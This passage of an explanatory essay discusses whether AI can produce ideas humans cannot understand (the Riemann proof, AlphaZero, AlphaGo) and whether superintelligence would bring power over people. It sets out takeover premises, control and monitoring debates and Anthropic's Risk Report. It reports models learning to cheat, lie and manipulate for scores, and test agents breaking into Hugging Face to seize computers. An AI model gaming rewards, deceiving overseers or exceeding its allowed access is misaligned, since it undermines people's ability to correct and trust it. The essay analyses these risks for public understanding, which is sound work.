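He supports this with a counting argument. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only six shorter ones (0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11), so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter description. The same is true at every length. Some decisions therefore have no explanation that is shorter than their full record and loses nothing relevant.

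The argument is sound, but it does not show how many important decisions are like this. Most strings are incompressible because they are random, whereas a good decision usually depends on some regularity in the world. Complete accuracy is also a very strict demand. An explanation such as "We would have approved the loan if you earned £200 a month more" can be true and useful to the applicant while leaving out most of what the system did.

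For now, the Riemann proof fits Yampolskiy's description quite well. Hardly anyone can read the complete proof's 76,000 lines, and Holtz's six readable pages leave out the hardest part. But the complete proof shrank by 99.6 per cent in five days, so its original length was a poor guide to how short a full explanation could be.

Yampolskiy also says that no human could understand an idea that requires an IQ above 250. That number is falsely precise, since the IQ scale has no meaning above about 200. His warning about dishonest explanations is more useful. A system that understands its audience could give people a convincing but false explanation, and where there is no formal claim to check, they might not notice that it is false.

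### Using an idea from a machine

Doing something new with a discovery is the best sign that people have understood it. The clearest case so far began in August, when Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't prove it then, but did prove that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line, up from the previous record of slightly more than five-twelfths. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the work and related it to earlier research.

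Other mathematicians soon used the result. The references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) include a new proof by Youness Lamzouri from September and a paper from October that raises the share to 67.35 per cent. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, gives another proof, based on two older papers, and asks whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude. Perhaps someone could have, but a proof is much easier to find once people know that one exists.

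People have also learned from machines that give no explanation. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for patterns that accompanied its choice of one plan over another. They kept only patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and practice with unusual puzzles may account for some of the improvement.

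In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play its 37th move in the second game about once in ten thousand times. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used a superhuman program to score 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had hardly changed for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo's victory, and players tried new moves more often. They could train with strong programs by then, so memorising the programs' favourite openings probably explains part of the improvement. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks the Riemann proof may be a moment for mathematics similar to AlphaGo's match with Lee.

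The essayist Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, points out that top chess players have learned a good deal from programs but still can't beat them. Grandmasters explain many of the best program's moves after the game, so he exaggerates when he adds that Magnus Carlsen can't even understand what it does or why. Even so, people can learn ideas one at a time from a stronger mind and still fall further behind it.

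### Did an "alien mind" do it?

Business Today quotes the technology executive Alexandr Wang as saying that nothing humanity has accomplished compares with the Riemann proof in "sheer intellectual might", and that it came with the help of "an alien mind that we don’t understand". He thinks the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every other field are easier, so AI has enough intelligence to beat the best humans everywhere but still needs know-how, "plumbing" and experiments.

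Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, replied that inventing calculus or relativity was a deeper achievement. The distinction is reasonable because Alpöge and Claude had a precise target, which Riemann had set in 1859, and could use a checker to confirm that they had reached it. Newton and Leibniz had neither, and they had to create the idea of an instantaneous rate of change before anyone could prove theorems about it. However, proving a theorem can also require new concepts, and mathematicians can't judge how deep the ones in this proof are until they have understood it.

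Wang's ranking by difficulty has another weakness. Mathematics offers exact feedback and needs no experiments, so success there is weaker evidence of ability in work without these advantages. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

"Alien" fairly describes how little anyone knows about what happens inside Claude, but it doesn't describe the mathematics. The proof extends a method from 1969, and Rubinstein's account connects it to elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century. A person also chose the direction of the work. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician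 in Rome, had spent almost 12 years on his own proof without AI. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, found the draft credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it is far from ready. If the proof holds up, a person could have proved the result without AI, by another route.

All these results answered questions humans had asked, in terms humans can define. They are strong evidence that AI can find what people have failed to find, but not that there are truths humans cannot understand.

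### Does AI ask good questions of its own?

The nearest thing to an example from 2026 is the August result. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product of the request about the Riemann hypothesis, and says that Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. So Claude answered a question that nobody had set it that day, but the question was an old one, since mathematicians had been raising the proven share of zeros on the critical line for decades.

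The √X chain of theta lifts is a better candidate for a new concept, because Alpöge credits its length to Claude and says it astonished him. But the chain was still a step towards a goal someone else had set. There is no well-documented case yet of an AI posing a question that mathematicians then took up because they found it fruitful.

Such a case would take time to recognise. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, became important because hundreds of later papers and books worked out what would follow if it were true. AI systems have had only months to produce questions at this level, and people have mostly asked them for answers. A fairer test would be to let a system propose its own problems and see, after several years, how many mathematicians had chosen to work on. Training a system to pose good problems would be harder than training it to prove theorems, because Lean can check a proof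 but not whether a question is worth asking.

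## Would far greater intelligence mean power over people?

Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but this gave it no power over anyone. Power here means the ability to change the world as one wants, even when others object. Some researchers expect a superintelligence to have so much power that people could no longer resist it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, calls this an AI takeover. In such a takeover, AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

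The argument that greater intelligence could lead to this has four premises:

1. A superintelligence could devise much better technology and strategies than people can (intelligence).
2. It could put them into practice, which takes money, equipment or helpers (access).
3. It could then gain control of resources such as factories, computers and weapons before anyone stopped it (opportunity).
4. It would have aims that conflict with people's, and would use its control to pursue them (aims).

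If each of the four premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were unrelated, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent. But they are related, because a more intelligent system may also be better at getting access and finding opportunities.

### Small advantages in a conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest case for the first three premises in their 2025 book and on its website, If Anyone Builds It. They argue that human brains are far from the limits of physics, and that a machine could think thousands of times faster than a person, work without sleep, and exchange experiences with its own copies, even if the quality of its thinking was no better than ours. They add that a large lead in one or two respects might be enough, because groups of people have repeatedly dominated others with much the same brains through fairly small advantages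 in science, technology and planning. They give the Spanish conquistadors as an example.

A formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War shows how a small advantage can decide a battle:

fighting strength = e × N²

Here N is the number of fighters and e is how effective each one is. The number is squared because a larger army fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more people. If two armies of 1,000 fight to the end and one side's soldiers are 25 per cent more effective, that side wins with about 450 survivors. But an army outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers 100 times as effective to match its opponent.

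Small advantages can also compound. If two economies start out the same size and one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 5, the first will be about ten times as large as the second after 50 years.

### Mexico, Peru and China

The conquest of Mexico is weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. His men had steel, guns and horses, and they planned well. For the final siege they built 13 small warships, carried them over the mountains in pieces and launched them on the lake around the city.

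The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, killing hundreds of them. Smallpox then reached the city and killed a large share of its people, including the new emperor. When Cortés came back, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, mostly from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

Lanchester's formula suggests how much the allies mattered. If 900 Spaniards had fought 90,000 defenders alone, each would have had to be 10,000 times as effective as a defender. In hand-to-hand fighting, where strength grows only in proportion to numbers, the figure would still have been 100. With 90,000 allies beside them, a modest advantage could decide the outcome.

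In Peru, surprise mattered more. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, at a meeting while his army of many thousands camped nearby. Pizarro knew how Cortés had captured the Aztec emperor, but Atahualpa apparently did not. But the Spaniards also benefited from a recent Inca civil war, perhaps set off by an epidemic that killed the previous ruler, and from the support of several peoples under Inca rule.

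The First Opium War of 1839–42 shows what technology can do without help from disease. Britain defeated China, a far larger country, with steamships and better guns, although disease killed many more British soldiers than the fighting did. Britain won Hong Kong and access to five ports, but it did not rule China. Better weapons were not enough for the Norse settlers who reached Newfoundland about a thousand years ago. They had iron weapons, which the local people lacked, but they were few and far from home, and they soon left.

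These cases support the claim that better technology and planning can bring control, especially with local help. They are weak evidence about intelligence, because the conquistadors were no cleverer than the Aztecs. They had inherited steel, horses and gunpowder from centuries of work by other people. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that if equally intelligent people can have such unequal armies, a difference in intelligence might produce a much larger gap. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but no historical conquest can test it.

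A superintelligence might gain numbers by copying itself, and allies among people who expected to profit. But copies need computers, which people own, and allies can change sides.

### Does a ruler have to be better at everything?

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks an AI could dominate people while remaining worse than them at some tasks. In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (Noahpinion, March 2026), he points out that humans took control of the planet even though rabbits distinguish sounds better and chimpanzees have better short-term memories. The claim about chimpanzees is disputed, because people who practise the same memory test do about as well.

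An AI that still makes silly mistakes could be dangerous if it were strong in the abilities that decide a conflict and could get help with the others, so its mistakes are little reason to feel safe. Smith suspects that people are already close to the maximum at some things, such as recommending a film. He expects AI's biggest advantages to come from speed, memory and the ability to read a whole scientific literature in minutes.

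He bets that AI could already defeat humans if it had three things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. He offers no calculation and admits he might be wrong. Only the long-term memory is even partly a mental ability, and the rest of the list is about what the AI has access to. He suggests that people who don't want to hand over control should consider restricting autonomy, robots or the automation of AI production.

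### The case that intelligence is not power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case against the argument. They think that discussions of superintelligence confuse capability (what a system can do) with power (the ability to change one's environment). A model's power depends not only on how its developers build it but also on what people let it control, so institutions and laws can stop capability from turning into power. They expect that control "will primarily be in the hands of people and organizations", and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

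They also object to comparing AI with people who have no tools. Human brains have hardly changed since the Stone Age, but people with modern technology can alter the climate and would seem superintelligent to their ancestors. The fair comparison is between an AI acting alone and people who have AI working for them. For example, a bank can use AI to guard against an equally capable AI burglar.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the best possible performance in many important tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction now looks less likely to hold, since AI systems had matched superforecasters on one benchmark by July 2026. The experiments on persuasion measured changes in people's opinions on political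 issues, so they don't test the prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan adds that new abilities take time to spread, because developers have to turn a model into useful products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to change how they work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would give little protection against a system inside an AI company, because these companies use their strongest models before releasing them.

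A harder problem is that people can rely on AI defenders only if the defenders do what they are supposed to do. If the attacker and the defender are copies of one model, they may share the same faults, and the experiments on cheating show that bad behaviour can spread between agents. This is one reason the AI Futures Project rejects the view that controlling AI systems would be enough if their aims were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best when people can choose from several independent systems, none far ahead of the others.

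dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes the disagreement as being about a single step. People who fear superintelligence treat greater capability as leading almost inevitably to greater power, so they concentrate on keeping control of powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the step from capability to power. dkalish doubts that the obstacles will hold for long, because companies want profits and the United States and China are racing each other.

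### Why don't the cleverest people rule?

The best scientists rarely govern, though we might expect them to if intelligence brought power. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American research that led to the bomb. But the army considered Einstein a security risk and kept him out of the project, and he had no control over what the government did with his advice.

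Political power depends on things that intelligence doesn't directly supply, such as money, votes, loyal supporters and the legal right to give orders. Many clever people also don't want power. A mathematician may prefer proving theorems to running a country, but that preference isn't evidence about whether mathematicians could run one.

One reply, in line with Yudkowsky's view of the human range, is that people differ too little in intelligence to test the argument. Even the cleverest person alive has only 24 hours in a day and millions of rivals who are nearly as clever. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is larger, and chimpanzees now depend on human decisions for their survival. That comparison has a weakness too, since a person alone in a forest has little power over chimpanzees. Humans came to dominate other animals through cooperation and through tools they improved over many generations.

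But a better reply is that an AI, unlike a person, can be copied. If Einstein could have made a million copies of himself, they could have staffed an army, a civil service and every laboratory in the country. So a copied AI should be compared with a nation rather than an individual, and nations with better science have often had power over others. This comparison depends on the copies working together and on someone giving them enough computers.

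### One mind in two positions

The effect of access is easier to see by comparing two identical systems. Suppose a fungus is destroying wheat, and both systems are asked to find a resistant variety. On the first morning, both come up with the same 100 candidates, each with a 2 per cent chance of working.

The first system can only give advice. It sends its list to a ministry, which has enough money and land to test five candidates. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. If all five fail, the system has to persuade officials to pay for another season.

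The other system has a large budget, its own laboratories and thousands of copies to run them. It tests all 100 candidates at once, and its chance of success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. It still has to wait for the wheat to grow. But if it succeeds, it can sell the seed, spend the income on more laboratories, and start on the next problem while the adviser is waiting for a reply. After a few years, farmers might depend on it for their seed, which would give it some power over them even though it was no more intelligent than the adviser.

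That power would still have limits. A court could cancel its patents, a bank could freeze its account, and the government could take over the laboratories. But people would have to be willing to use these remedies, and they might hesitate if doing so meant losing the harvest.

The adviser still has some power. If its advice turned out well 19 times out of 20, busy officials might stop checking it, and their approval would become a formality. It could also influence them by choosing which five of its 100 candidates to put at the top of the list. A system limited to advice has as much power as its listeners give it, and a more intelligent adviser would probably earn more trust. The ministry might eventually decide that it would be cheaper to let the system run the trials itself. An intelligent system can gain access this way without deception or force, simply because it is useful.

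### Would it have aims of its own?

The wheat example leaves out the premise about aims. A system with laboratories and money might do exactly what its owners wanted. The power would then belong to the owners, and any danger would come from them rather than from the system.

Christiano thinks current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. His main example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took over the computers running their test. He thinks an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course, except that the agents would come to see humans as obstacles and would want to take control permanently.

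Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that there is little evidence the agents in the same incident acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody noticed, so the agents had learned to cheat. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and a huge computing budget in a poorly secured environment, and turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. The article says misuse by governments and criminals is a far more obvious danger, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous aims in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

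The two sides agree on much of what happened. For the argument about power to hold, a system only has to persistently pursue a goal people don't share. It does not have to have volition or consciousness, and a learned habit of chasing scores could be enough. Christiano has the better case on that point. But the two things he says were missing are what would turn a break-in into a takeover, and the incident does not show how likely they are to appear in a more capable system.

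Christiano estimates that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be roughly even. He expects the actual chance to be lower but still very high, and says there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base a number on. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. She expects that if AI research becomes a loop of AI improving AI, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The article notes that many premises of these arguments are still hotly contested.

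### Safe because they are weak

The risk from existing models was probably low in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued this partly from its models' abilities and partly from their inclinations. It said the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment (harmful aims that nobody intended) that Anthropic had missed.

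In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion but not with much of its reasoning. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and training in good behaviour contributed less to their confidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

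A simple calculation shows why the reason for the low risk matters. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is capable of causing one, has aims that lead it to try, and gets past the safeguards. Suppose the chances are 1 per cent, 10 per cent and 50 per cent. (These figures are invented, and each assumes that the earlier conditions are met.) Then:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

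If later models are certain to be capable enough, and harmful aims and failed safeguards are no more likely than before, the risk rises a hundredfold to 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 20. To bring it back to 1 in 2,000, developers would have to make harmful aims or failed safeguards a hundred times less likely, and they would need tests good enough to show that they had succeeded. More capable models might also be harder to contain, which would raise the risk further.

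Anthropic's report lists the possibility that capabilities and inclinations will change suddenly as models get larger. A reassuring result for one model may therefore be a poor guide to the next. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had finished training two newer internal models, according to The Indian Express.
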